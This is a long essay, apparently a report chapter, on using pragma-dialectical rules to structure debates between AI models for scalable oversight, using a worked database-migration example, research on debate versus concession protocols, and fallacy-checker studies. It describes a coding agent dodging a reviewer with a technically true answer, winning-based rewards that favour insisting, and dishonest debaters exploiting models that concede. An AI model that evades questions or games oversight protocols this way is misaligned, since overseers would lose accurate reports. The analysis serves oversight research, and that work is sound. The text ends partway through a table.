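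### Why critical discussion offers no such guarantee

To prove that a protocol favours true answers, researchers have to define the right answer, limit what the debaters can compute, and specify how the dialogue is scored. The rules of critical discussion do none of this. They let an antagonist challenge every subclaim in a long argument, but give no guidance on which to challenge when time is short. An antagonist who knows that one of forty claims is false, but not which, may run out of time before reaching it. Van Eemeren and Garssen do not promise that the procedure will find such errors, since they describe argumentation as informal justification.

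Follow-up questions create another difficulty when a person questions a single model, because its answers influence what the person asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* therefore requires any limit on the risk of error to hold whatever course the dialogue takes. A list of critical questions provides no such limit, and an agent could answer in a way that leads the reviewer away from the fault.

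The formal protocols still need something like an opening stage. In Li and colleagues' protocol, everyone must agree beforehand on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. This rule serves much the same purpose as an agreed argument scheme. A designer can borrow a critical question from these protocols without adopting their mathematics: "How many of these claims would have to be false for your conclusion to fail?"

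### Questioning the test copy

The agent claims that the migration will lose no records. If it divides this claim into forty parts, one for each table in the database, an error in any part defeats the whole claim, so sampling a few tables would be a poor test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the less precise ones. The manager can do something similar by having a program compare every record in the test copy before and after the migration. The models then need to argue only about whether the test resembles tonight's migration.

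The reviewer first asks about the age of the copy, which is four months old. The database administrator makes a new copy at 6 p.m., and the agent repeats the test. The program finds all 200,000 records intact, and the agent attaches the log. Customers will be using the website tonight, so the reviewer then asks whether anyone was changing records during the test.

"The script copied all 200,000 records without a single error," the agent replies. This is true, but it breaks the relevance rule because it leaves out changes made during the test and so does not address the difference the reviewer asked about. A judge could easily miss this, because the reply sounds like an answer and has some bearing on whether the migration is safe.

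When the reviewer points this out, the agent admits that nobody was changing records during the first test. It runs the test again while another program repeats the 340 changes that customers made between 1 a.m. and 3 a.m. the night before. The test now resembles tonight's migration in this respect, so the analogy is stronger. But the new log shows that three customers' addresses have reverted to older versions, which counts as a loss under the definition that both models accepted. By answering the question properly, the agent has produced evidence against its own standpoint. If its reward depended only on winning, it would have done better to keep repeating that there were no errors.

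## Concluding stage: concession, agreement and truth

The coding agent claimed that the migration could run tonight without losing any customer records, but three addresses have now reverted in its own test. The concluding rule requires the agent to withdraw the claim. If the agent had defended the claim successfully, the rule would have required the reviewer to withdraw its doubt.

### When a party has to give way

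Under the concluding rule, someone who opposes a proposal must either name an objection or drop their opposition, but people often do neither. Krabbe (2007), in *Predicaments of the Concluding Stage*, recalls a textbook exercise about a department store considering whether to employ former prisoners. Mrs Hans, an employee, eventually admits that she can't say anything more against the idea, but adds, "But I still can't agree to it".

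To apply the rule, the parties have to know whether a defence has succeeded. Hardly any real argument is safe from every possible criticism, so pragma-dialectics asks only whether a defence is conclusive within this discussion, given what these two parties agreed at the start. Krabbe pieces the definition together from several of the fifteen rules. A claim counts as successfully defended in two cases:

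- It has passed a test that the parties agreed on in the opening stage.
- The protagonist has given an argument for it, and has successfully defended every part of that argument that the antagonist questioned.

The antagonist must have had every opportunity to ask. Once both parties have had their say, a disputed claim that meets neither condition counts as successfully attacked. Krabbe concludes that somebody always has to retract when a discussion reaches the concluding stage, although van Eemeren and Grootendorst allow an outcome in which nobody does.

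Under this definition, a defence can be conclusive even if it rests on a premise that nobody questioned. Suppose the agent says that its 6 p.m. test lost no records, because a program compared all 200,000 before and after and would have detected any change. The reviewer questions only whether the comparison took place, and the log confirms that it did. The defence is now conclusive, although nobody has checked that the program would detect any change. A judge who is told only that the agent won will not know that this premise went unchecked.

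The parties also have to agree that they have finished. As boys, Krabbe and his brother ended their arguments by stating an opinion and shouting "Bang!", and whoever remembered to do so first won. For critical discussion, Krabbe proposes that either party may ask to conclude at any moment, but incurs a small fine if the other refuses. The fine discourages a party from trying to stop just after it has scored a point. The discussion also ends if both parties pass in consecutive turns. Michael and colleagues' debates instead encouraged stopping, because the judge incurred a penalty for continuing.

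### A debater that could not concede

Standard debate usually forbids retraction, so every debate finishes in disagreement and an outsider decides.

An example in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* shows the effect. The task is to identify the correct intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 defends 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o defends 6, which is 3 + 3, but never produces an equation that works. Its best attempt, 3 × 7 + 3, uses only three of the four numbers. In the fourth round it acknowledges that its opponent's solution is valid but criticizes it for using fractions, and then defends 6 for another round.

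In a critical discussion, GPT-4o would have had to retract once it could not answer the demand for an equation. The judge chose 3/7 anyway, so the ban on conceding only wasted some time. The ban would do more harm in a dispute the judge could not follow, where the most useful information might be that one debater had run out of arguments.

### Letting the models change their answers

In July 2026, the same researchers published a protocol called disagreement resolution, in which the models may concede. They drew on research into mediation and on Double Crux, a technique in which two people look for the point on which their disagreement depends. They also cite an article by van Eemeren and Houtlosser on strategic manoeuvring, but they do not use the four stages or the ten rules of critical discussion.

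1. Two models, called consultants, answer a multiple-choice question independently and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict between them, and says whose argument is stronger on each.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, for at most five turns.
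5. A weaker model acts as judge and gives the final answer. It may overrule an agreement.

The researchers tested the protocol on 620 real disagreements in which exactly one consultant was right. Of these, 367 were between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 253 were between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from three very difficult collections, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives the average accuracy over the twelve combinations of consultant pair, collection and judge.

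| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants, who do not see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant alone | 64.6% |

A judge who chose between the two consultants' answers at random would score 50%, so debate was no better than chance here. Disagreement resolution was better than chance, but a judge who knew which consultant was usually right and always chose its answer would have done better.

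The averages combine very different results from the two pairs of models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, disagreement resolution reached 67.6%, slightly more than Kimi K2 alone (64.9%) and far more than debate (46.3%). With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, well below Claude alone (64.4%) and only 4.3 points above debate. Debate did better in two of the twelve comparisons, both with this pair. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges reached the right answer about 38% of the time with this pair's discussions, compared with about 57% with two independent sets of arguments.

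To test whether disagreement resolution succeeded only because the stronger consultant won the weaker one over, the researchers dropped questions at random until each consultant was right about half the time. Following either consultant on every question would then score only 50%. Debate averaged about 42% and disagreement resolution about 59%, so the concessions must have carried some information about who was right.

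How informative the concessions were depended on the model. The researchers report what share of each model's moves went from a right answer to a wrong one, from wrong to right, and so on. Readers can work out from these shares how readily each model conceded.

| Model | Gave up its answer when wrong | Gave up its answer when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
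| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o abandoned right answers as readily as wrong ones, so its concessions were worthless as evidence. Kimi K2 was the best of the four models at abandoning wrong answers and keeping right ones, which may be why its pair did best. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may concede more selectively.

The models' stated confidence did not help much either. The researchers converted "high", "medium" and "low" into probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%, then measured the average squared error, for which 0 is perfect. They call the models well calibrated when they kept or adopted a right answer (errors of 0.07 to 0.14) and badly calibrated when they kept or adopted a wrong one (0.41 to 0.55). But a model that always said "high" would have errors of 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so the models probably expressed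 high confidence most of the time in both cases.

The researchers prove that concession beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the consultants are reasonably calibrated. If each consultant's average error is at most β, both end up right in at least 1 − 8β of cases. That bound is informative only if β is below 0.125, but the four models' average errors over all their moves were between 0.24 and 0.27. The proof therefore adds little support for using disagreement resolution with these models, and the evidence for it is experimental.

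Instructions did not make the models better at judging when to concede. In one variation, the researchers told a consultant either to seek agreement or to resist it, but this changed the number of correct verdicts on 126 questions by at most one.

### When a concession is better than a verdict

Both pairs of consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was allowed to overrule these agreements but accepted 605 of the 607 it saw. The agreements are closer than a debate verdict to a resolution in the pragma-dialectical sense, because one party gave up its standpoint.

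*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* includes a formula that makes the trade-off clear. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right side when the two models still disagree. Apart from small corrections for judges who ignore what the models have said,

accuracy ≈ P(both right) + q × P(still disagree).

If both models end up wrong, the judge is almost always wrong too, so this case adds almost nothing to accuracy. In a debate the models always disagree, so accuracy is q.

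As an invented example, suppose both models end up right in 60% of cases, both end up wrong in 37%, and they still disagree in 3%. If the judge decides a share q of open disputes correctly, disagreement resolution has an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.03q. This is higher than debate's accuracy of q only if q is below 0.60/0.97, or about 0.62. A judge who decides 50% of open disputes correctly would reach 61.5% accuracy with disagreement resolution and 50% with debate. For a judge who decides 80% correctly, the figures would be 62.4% with disagreement resolution and 80% with debate.

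The threshold of 0.60/0.97 is the share of agreements that are correct, so a designer has to compare how often the models are right when they agree with how often the judge is right when they don't. The calculation assumes that q is the same in both protocols. It may differ, because a dispute that survives five turns of discussion is probably harder than average, but with only 3% of disputes left open this would change the result very little.

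The experiments fit this reasoning. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did without help. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. An expert who can follow the arguments should therefore prefer to hear both sides.

The researchers assume that the consultants follow their instructions and reason honestly. They suggest that a dishonest model would damage both protocols about equally, but the pattern of concessions makes this doubtful. Against an opponent like GPT-4o, which gave up right answers 86% of the time, a dishonest model would only have to keep insisting. In a debate the honest opponent cannot give in, so the judge at least sees its objections. The researchers also tested only finished models. Training that rewarded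 agreement might teach models to agree whatever the evidence.

### Agreement without persuasion

Experiments with larger groups show how easily models can agree for poor reasons. Several models answer a question, read one another's replies, and may then change their answers. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although no model has to defend an assigned answer.

In *Who Convinced Whom* (2026), groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous settled on the majority's first answer in 73–83% of cases, depending on the model. Following a majority is sensible when its members reached their answer independently, but these groups often reinforced the majority's answer when it was wrong. Over twelve rounds, changes of answer became rare while agreement spread, so a late unanimous vote was weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

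*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of discussion removed nearly all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A vote to verify the answer corrected errors when the researchers held it before the discussion, but not after. This is a good reason to have each model check a claim before it learns what the others think.

Groups can also lose right answers that their members have already found. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), at least one member of a team of small models found the right answer to a hard arithmetic problem independently in 53.0% of cases, but the team's final answer was right in only 20.7%. The team therefore lost the right answer in more than half of the cases where a member had found it. Even a good team would lose some, because it would not recognise the right answer every time it appeared.

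*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts communication failures by cause and reports premature consensus in 1,913 records of models working together. In 1,053 of these records, the models agreed because others agreed, or took agreement itself as evidence. In another 153, the agreement concealed an unresolved conflict. A designer could detect some of these conflicts by asking each model to state in its own words what the group has agreed.

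*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when an agreement is safe to act on. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B discussed exam questions over four rounds. They ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they had first disagreed. Each model also gave a probability for every possible answer. All three may choose B, for example, while each gives C a probability of 30%. Averaging their probabilities preserves that doubt, which a vote would hide.

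Wang and colleagues used questions with known answers to set a cut-off for this average probability, so that the answers reaching it would include the right one at least 95% of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every answer that reaches the cut-off. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question. In the final round, this method flagged 81.9% of the wrong agreements for a person to check.

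The 95% figure is an average over many questions, and it holds only if the new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off. Simpler rules, such as passing a question to a person whenever the highest probability is too low, caught wrong agreements about equally well. The method also takes up people's time. Even so, it shows that a model's uncertainty can be informative if somebody first compares it with known results. A designer could apply the same check to the "high" confidence of the consultants in disagreement resolution.

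### Whether a reasonable resolution is nearer the truth

Models that followed all the rules of critical discussion might avoid many of these false agreements. Pragma-dialecticians and philosophers who think arguments should provide justified beliefs have long disagreed about whether following the rules would also lead to agreement on true answers.

In *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation*, Lumer argues that differences of opinion are worth resolving because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and false beliefs lead to bad decisions. Agreement removes the contradiction but may leave both people with the false belief. If nothing connects their agreement to the evidence, what they agree on will be true only by chance. Someone may even have to disagree with everyone else to be right, as in Lumer's example of Galileo. He therefore asks for justified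 consensus.

AI models can easily agree on a conclusion without agreeing on the reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) reports that, after a round of ordinary discussion, 5.0% of the models in agreeing groups gave no identifiable steps of reasoning. When the researchers required each model to name a ground for its claims, this fell to 0.3%, and the models' reasoning also matched more closely. A similar requirement is easy to add to the concluding stage, where a model that withdraws its doubt would have to say which argument removed it. Two models can still share a bad reason, so the requirement brings them closer to Lumer's justified consensus but does not guarantee it.

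In *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, Siegel (2024) makes the related objection that a discussion can follow the rules perfectly and still end in a poorly supported conclusion.

Garssen (2023), in *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, had already replied to an earlier version of this objection. He says pragma-dialecticians never claimed to justify standpoints. A winning standpoint has survived a critical test, and the parties may keep it for now. If they overlooked a flaw in the reasoning, they have reached only a "quasi-resolution" rather than a resolution on the merits. Garssen thinks no theory of argumentation can supply an infallible way to identify true starting points, and that people often have to ask experts in the relevant field.

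Siegel asks why anyone should then care that a standpoint has survived. An opponent could admit that the standpoint had passed the test and still reject it, because Garssen does not claim that passing is a reason to believe anything. Siegel traces the problem to Popper, who held that no belief ever has positive support. Siegel argues that, on this view, even a devastating criticism gives no reason to reject a standpoint.

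This is a strong objection to Popper's view, but a designer can use the rules without adopting that view. Passing a test is evidence for a claim if a false claim would probably have failed. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a script is safe, and a test would pass every safe script and catch 80% of faulty ones. If the script passes, the chance that it is safe rises to about 83%. If the test would catch only 10% of faulty scripts, the chance rises to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a critic. Surviving a capable reviewer's objections is evidence for a claim, but surviving those of a model that gives up right and wrong answers equally often is almost no evidence.

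So the rules help only to the extent that they make the testing more severe. They do this by protecting the antagonist's right to ask questions and obliging the protagonist to answer, but they cannot ensure that the antagonist asks good questions.

Garssen's idea of a quasi-resolution is useful, but with it he concedes a good deal to his critics, because recognising a quasi-resolution can require a standard that neither party holds. Garssen says that people almost always discover a quasi-resolution in hindsight or from outside the discussion. Oversight needs a procedure for checking from outside, because hindsight may come too late.

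Botting (2010) makes the strongest claim on behalf of pragma-dialectics in *A Pragma-Dialectical Default on the Question of Truth*. He accepts that a single agreement may be worthless, but argues that repeated discussions tend towards the truth. His example is a group of gamblers who all believe in the gambler's fallacy and agree on how a coin will land next. Their predictions keep failing. If they also accept what they see, their commitments eventually contradict one another and they have to drop the fallacy. People carry such commitments from one discussion to the next, so errors do not survive indefinitely. He compares consensus to eyesight, which sometimes deceives people but is generally reliable, and concludes that an agreement is likely to be true unless there is evidence against it.

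Botting supports this with a 1944 dispute between the philosophers Felix Kaufmann and Ernest Nagel. Nagel imagined a patient whose two doctors accept the same facts but follow different rules and reach different conclusions. It is "small comfort" to the patient that each doctor is right by his own rules. Kaufmann thought it would become clear over time which rules were better, because they would lead to more successful predictions.

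The patient, however, needs the right treatment now. The operations manager also needs the right answer now, because he or she could lose data tonight that can't be recovered later. Botting's argument also depends on two conditions that an oversight dialogue may not meet. First, somebody has to find out whether the agreed answer was right, but a damaged customer record might go unnoticed for months. Second, the models must be able to learn from the result, but a model normally starts each dialogue without the commitments it made in the last one, unless somebody supplies a record of them.

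A designer cannot take Botting's default for granted either. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which they had initially disagreed, they almost always came to agree, but usually on a wrong answer. They may be more reliable when they agree from the start. A designer can test this by checking a sample of each kind of agreement against known answers, and should treat agreement as a sign of truth only where the check shows that it is one.

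### The outcome of the migration

At 9.30 p.m. the agent retracts its original standpoint. It then proposes another, that the migration can run tonight without losing any records if the company takes the website offline from 1 a.m. to 3 a.m. The manager is willing to accept the outage, which changes the first starting point, so a new discussion begins. The agent cites the test in which nobody was changing records and all 200,000 stayed intact. The reviewer withdraws its doubt immediately.

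Under the rules, the agent has now defended its new standpoint conclusively. Before acting on the agreement, the manager asks each model separately to list the premises that nobody has tested. The reviewer's list includes the assumption that only customers using the website change records at night. The manager asks the database administrator about this, and he finds that a billing program updates records at 2 a.m.

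The two models had reached a quasi-resolution, and someone outside their discussion had to discover it. The reviewer raises its doubt again. The agent suggests pausing the billing program, but by 11 p.m. it has not shown that the program would resume correctly. The manager ends the discussion and records the outcome.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | The migration waits a week. |
| The agent conceded | Running the script while customers use the website can lose records. In a test with 340 changes, three addresses reverted to older versions. |
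| The reviewer conceded | The script copied all 200,000 records correctly when nothing else was changing them. |
| Both accepted, then withdrew | Taking the website offline is enough to make the migration safe. |
| Nobody settled | Whether the migration is safe with the website offline and the billing program paused. |
| Nobody tested | Whether the comparison program notices every kind of change, and whether the live server behaves like the test server. |

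The manager will give both models this record when they resume next week. They can start from the two concessions, and the agent will have to deal with the billing program first.

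## Enforcing the rules: programs, models and people

A week later, the coding agent and the reviewer resume their discussion of the migration. Last time, the reviewer noticed when the agent dodged a question. But a reviewer trying to win has no reason to report its own violations, and it may accuse the agent of violations it didn't commit, so the manager wants a separate rule checker.

### Who can check which rule

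Most of the ten rules have a part that a program can check, a part that requires understanding what a sentence means, and sometimes a part that depends on facts outside the transcript.

| Rule | A program can check | A model has to judge | Only a person can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freedom | That both parties get their turns | Whether a remark is a threat or a personal attack | |
| 2. Obligation to defend | That every challenge gets a reply | Whether the reply is a defence | |
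| 3. Standpoint | That quotations are exact | Whether a paraphrase is fair | |
| 4. Relevance | | Whether a reason bears on the standpoint | |
| 5. Unexpressed premise | | Which premise an argument needs | |
| 6. Starting point | That a premise is on the agreed list | Whether a reworded premise is still the same one | Whether the judge accepts it too |
| 7. Validity | That a formal proof is correct | Whether the proof matches the prose | |
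| 8. Argument scheme | That each critical question gets a reply | Whether the reply answers it | Facts the models have no access to, such as whether an expert really said something |
| 9. Concluding | That a retracted claim does not return | Whether a weaker wording amounts to a retraction | |
| 10. Language use | That key terms have a recorded definition | Whether a sentence is ambiguous | Whether the judge understood it |

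Designers should have a program enforce every rule it can, because it applies a rule the same way every time and debaters can't persuade it to make exceptions. When Turkstra and colleagues built ArgsBase, their deliberation interface, they first asked the moderator, a language model, to enforce all the turn-taking rules. It struggled, so they moved some of the rules into ordinary code, which stops anyone from speaking twice in a row and makes sure that the user speaks at least once every three turns. The moderator chooses the next speaker only when none of these constraints determines who it should be.

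### Dialogue games

Checking whether a challenge has gone unanswered is harder than counting turns, because the program has to identify which sentences are challenges. One solution is to make the parties choose their moves from a fixed menu, as in a formal dialogue game. Such a game also has rules for the order of moves, the commitments they create and how the game ends.

Each player's commitments go into a commitment store, an idea that theorists take from Charles Hamblin. The store lists what the player has to defend if asked. Both players can read both stores, but each can change only their own, by making moves.

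Krabbe formalised the argumentation stage of critical discussion in a system called CD1. According to Visser, CD1 follows the original model closely but lets a party make several moves in one turn, has parties criticise propositions one at a time, and leaves out the theory of speech acts. Krabbe sees formal systems as a theoretical laboratory for studying the properties of a set of rules.

Formalising the fifteen rules also shows where they are unclear, because a program has to accept or reject each move even where people could leave the question open. Krabbe thought CD1 departed from the rules by treating a request to check the starting points as a way for the protagonist to defend a premise, but Visser thinks van Eemeren and Grootendorst intended this. If the check fails, Visser lets the protagonist support the premise with a further argument, partly because the rule says "and" rather than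 "or". He also found no clear place in the model for a further argument about the link between a reason and a standpoint, so he had to choose one.

Visser's own basic game, crit1, allows one argument for one standpoint. The table combines some of his moves.

| Move | Who makes it | When | Effect on the player's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an argument | Protagonist | At the start | Adds the reason and its link to the standpoint |
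| Doubt the reason or the link | Antagonist | After the argument, or after the other part passes a check | None |
| Ask for a check | Protagonist | After a doubt | None |
| Claim a successful attack | Antagonist | After a failed check | None |
| Accept the argument | Antagonist | After the argument or a passed check | Adds the reason and the link, and the protagonist wins |
| Retract the argument | Protagonist | After a doubt or a successful attack | Removes the reason and the link, and the antagonist wins |

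Nobody may make the same move twice, so a game of crit1 lasts at most seven moves.

Suppose the models use crit1 to discuss the billing program, which the company would have to pause during the migration. The agent's standpoint is that billing will resume correctly tonight. Both models accept as a starting point that billing resumed correctly in three tests.

| Move | Agent's commitments afterwards | Reviewer's commitments afterwards |
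|---|---|---|
| Start | Billing will resume tonight. It resumed in the tests. | It resumed in the tests. |
| 1. The agent gives the tests as its argument. | Billing will resume tonight. It resumed in the tests. If it resumed in the tests, it will resume tonight. | It resumed in the tests. |
| 2. The reviewer doubts the link. | No change | No change |
| 3. The agent asks for a check of the link, which fails. | No change | No change |
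| 4. The reviewer claims a successful attack. | No change | No change |
| 5. The agent retracts its argument and loses. | Billing will resume tonight. | It resumed in the tests. |

The check fails because crit1 accepts only deductive logic, and three successful tests do not logically guarantee a fourth success. Under this standard, nearly every honest argument about the future would lose. Visser chose deductive logic to keep the basic game simple and expects later versions to use argument schemes or other kinds of reasoning. If the models had agreed that three tests under realistic conditions were enough, the check would have succeeded, and the reviewer would have had to accept the argument or doubt the test results.

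In the last row of the table, the agent's retraction removes the test results from its commitments, even though both models accepted them as a starting point. The same thing happens in Visser's own example of a delayed train. A debater could use this flaw to disown an inconvenient fact, so a designer should keep the starting points in a separate list that retractions do not affect.

An earlier version of the game, in *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014), leaves open whether the players are people or programs, and what strategies they use. Both versions assume that the players keep to the rules. In Visser's words, "cheating is not possible". Software can enforce the order of moves by refusing any move that is out of turn, and it can check the agent's commitments to reject a reviewer's doubt about something the agent never said. But it cannot ensure that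 the content of a move follows the rules. If the agent gives an irrelevant reason, the program will accept it as an argument like any other.

### Adding to the basic game

Visser's second game, crit2, adds the concluding stage to crit1 and gives each move a standard wording, such as "I doubt whether ... is acceptable". The third, crit3, also lets the protagonist argue more than once. After a failed check, the protagonist can support the reason or the link with another argument. When the antagonist doubts the link, the protagonist can add a second reason to strengthen the first. After retracting an argument, the protagonist can try a new one.

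In Visser's example of crit3, two people discuss going out for dinner. The protagonist says that the fridge is empty, but retracts this when the antagonist doubts it. He or she then argues that going out would not be unusual, because it is Friday and they have no other plans. The antagonist accepts the proposal on the 18th move. A judge would find the dialogue tedious to read, but could see which reasons the proposal now rests on.

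The program does not block every circular argument, so the reviewer has to object to some of them. Visser rules out the simplest kind by requiring a reason to be a different proposition from the claim it supports, but the rules of crit3 still allow a longer circle. The agent could argue that the migration is safe because billing will resume, and later that billing will resume because the migration is safe. The reviewer can then doubt that the migration is safe, since this is not among the starting points. The agent may not repeat its first argument, so it has to find a new one or retract.

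Crit3 is unsuitable for the migration without changes. It still covers only non-mixed differences, so the reviewer cannot argue that billing will fail. An antagonist also cannot take back an acceptance, so the agent would have won a week earlier, before anyone mentioned the billing program. A designer should add a move that reopens the game when new evidence turns up.

### Reply rules for free text

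People and language models do not normally argue in standard phrases. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* tests a compromise called PERSUASIO, in which debaters write ordinary sentences and a language model labels each one as a move. Its permitted replies are adapted from a system Henry Prakken published in 2006.

| After this move | The other side may |
|---|---|
| Claim something | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede or question it |
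| Ask why | Give a reason, make a further claim or retract |
| Give a reason | Ask why a premise is true, concede it or question it |
| Question a proposition | Claim it, claim the opposite or retract |
| Concede or retract | Make no direct reply |

These rules are less strict than Visser's. A debater can make several moves in one turn and return to earlier ones. However, the listed replies to a reason concern only its premises. They do not include doubting whether the premises support the claim, which is often where an argument fails.

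PERSUASIO updates each side's commitments after every turn, and a model decides whether two differently worded commitments mean the same thing. A debate ends when a debater concedes the opponent's original claim or retracts their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person takes part, the result is a draw.

The researchers ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in Britain. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 were between a person and a model, and 12 were between people. The 13 human debaters were computer science undergraduates. The models were GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions:

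- a single model that wrote its own replies
- a team of model agents that found the permitted replies, drafted several and chose the most persuasive
- the same team with access to a database of political arguments

This gave 22 debaters, whom the researchers ranked in two ways. The "logical" ranking was based on who won the debates. For the "subjective" ranking, 3,234 people in Britain read pairs of four-turn excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive, making 9,702 judgements in total.

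All nine model versions came above all 13 people in the subjective ranking. In the logical ranking, five students were in the top ten, and the student who came first had been only 15th in the subjective ranking. The two versions that readers found most persuasive, GPT-4o and Grok 3 with a team and a database, came 13th and 14th in the logical ranking.

The researchers conclude that sounding persuasive and arguing well are different abilities. Their persuasiveness ranking is well supported, since readers of different ages, sexes and political views produced similar rankings. Their logical ranking is weaker, because it defines arguing well as getting the opponent to give up. As the researchers acknowledge, each model decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, and no independent judge decided who had lost. A model that never gave up could not lose, however bad its arguments were,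 so the logical ranking may partly measure how rarely a model concedes.

In crit1, if a protagonist's argument fails a check, the protagonist's only legal move is to retract it. PERSUASIO cannot force a retraction this way because it has no agreed check that an argument could fail.

The experiment also had no debates without the reply rules, so it cannot show whether the rules improved anyone's arguments. The political question had no right answer, so the experiment could not test whether the rules would help a judge find the correct answer to a question that has one.

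### Naming the broken rule

The middle column of the first table depends on models being able to recognise fallacies. In *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) tested this ability with the pragma-dialectical rules. They took 43 fallacies from a textbook by van Eemeren and Grootendorst and wrote a close variant of each, for a total of 86 examples. They asked three OpenAI models which rule each example broke and why, and counted an answer as correct only if both the rule and the explanation were right.

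| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 49% | 13% |
| Question and definitions of the ten rules | 12% | 42% | 39% |
| Question and a worked example of the reasoning | 60% | 63% | 86% |

Giving the models only the rules made two of the three worse. With the definitions in the prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 misclassified every violation of the argument scheme rule, usually as a misrepresented standpoint or an invalid deduction. Worked examples helped all three models. The 86% figure may be somewhat too high, because the reasoning came from the same textbook as the test examples.

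Even with a worked example, GPT-4o's performance was uneven. It identified every violation of six rules, but only two of the six straw men and none of the four violations of the relevance rule. These samples are too small for the exact shares to mean much. All three models are also old, and current ones would probably do much better. A designer should still test a checker on each rule separately, because a good average can hide a rule that the checker never enforces.

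Models also find it easier to name the fallacy in an isolated sentence than to notice one in conversation. In *Beyond Detection*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 conversational scenarios in Chinese, covering six types of fallacy and five social settings, and observed how five models responded without being told to look for fallacies. Models that could classify fallacies well often failed to notice or resist them in these scenarios. Turkstra and colleagues saw something similar even though they asked the models to flag fallacies, as the models tended to change the subject or emphasise a more relevant point instead.

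All 12 people who tried ArgsBase found it easy to use and said it helped them consider several perspectives, although they had no other tool to compare it with. Moving a conversation along may be polite, but a judge in an oversight dialogue needs to know when a debater has broken a rule. The checker should therefore have no other job in the conversation and should answer a specific question about each move.

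### False alarms

Every example that Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz used contained a fallacy, so their results do not show how often a model would wrongly flag a sound argument. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tested models on sentences with and without fallacies. The models missed almost no fallacies but wrongly flagged many sound sentences, because they analysed them too strictly. Models designed for step-by-step reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 with extended thinking and o3-mini, raised more false alarms than DeepSeek V3 and Grok-2. The extra reasoning seems to have given them more opportunities to find fault.

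Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, explain why published false alarm rates are often too low. Researchers usually measure them on whatever their annotators did not label as a fallacy. This material includes many bare opinions, off-topic remarks and arguments that resemble no fallacy on the list, all of which are easy to recognise as harmless. The hard cases are sound arguments that use the same scheme as a fallacy. For example, citing a climatologist on the climate uses the same scheme as citing a talk-show host, but only the second is fallacious. In a sample of 183 supposedly sound items from four datasets, two annotators found only three of these hard cases.

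Singh and colleagues therefore had a model write the missing arguments. For each fallacious comment, it wrote a sound argument on the same topic with the same scheme. They then tested a small language model that they had trained on the CoCoLoFa dataset to detect fallacies. It wrongly flagged 16.6% of the dataset's own sound comments, but 58.9% of the new arguments. For a detector trained on Reddit discussions, the false-positive rate rose from 5.7% to 62.0%.

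To check whether the detector was just reacting to something odd about machine-written arguments, Singh and colleagues also had the model write arguments on the same topics with a different scheme. The detector labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched their new scheme, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. So it had learned to recognise schemes but not to tell whether an argument used them properly. Three general language models showed the same pattern without any training on these datasets.

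This is a serious problem for a rule checker, because the argument scheme rule forbids only the misuse of a scheme. The agent's argument from the test copy, for example, has the same wording whether or not the copy is up to date. Some researchers have begun to test for this. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition for fallacy detectors, includes sound arguments chosen to resemble particular fallacies. Singh and colleagues found the same overflagging there, though less of it.

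### An honest debater over twelve moves

Suppose two debaters make six moves each, and the checker wrongly flags a sound move with probability f. If its errors are independent, an honest debater who makes six sound moves gets at least one false flag with probability 1 − (1 − f)⁶. That debater gets 6f false flags on average.

For comparison, suppose the opponent commits fallacies in two of its six moves and the checker catches 80% of fallacies. The opponent then gets 2 × 0.8 + 4f flags on average. The 80% and the 2% rate in the table are invented. Singh and colleagues measured the table's other two rates on CoCoLoFa's own comments and on the matching sound arguments.

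| False alarm rate | Chance that the honest debater gets a flag | Honest debater's average flags | Dishonest debater's average flags |
|---|---|---|---|
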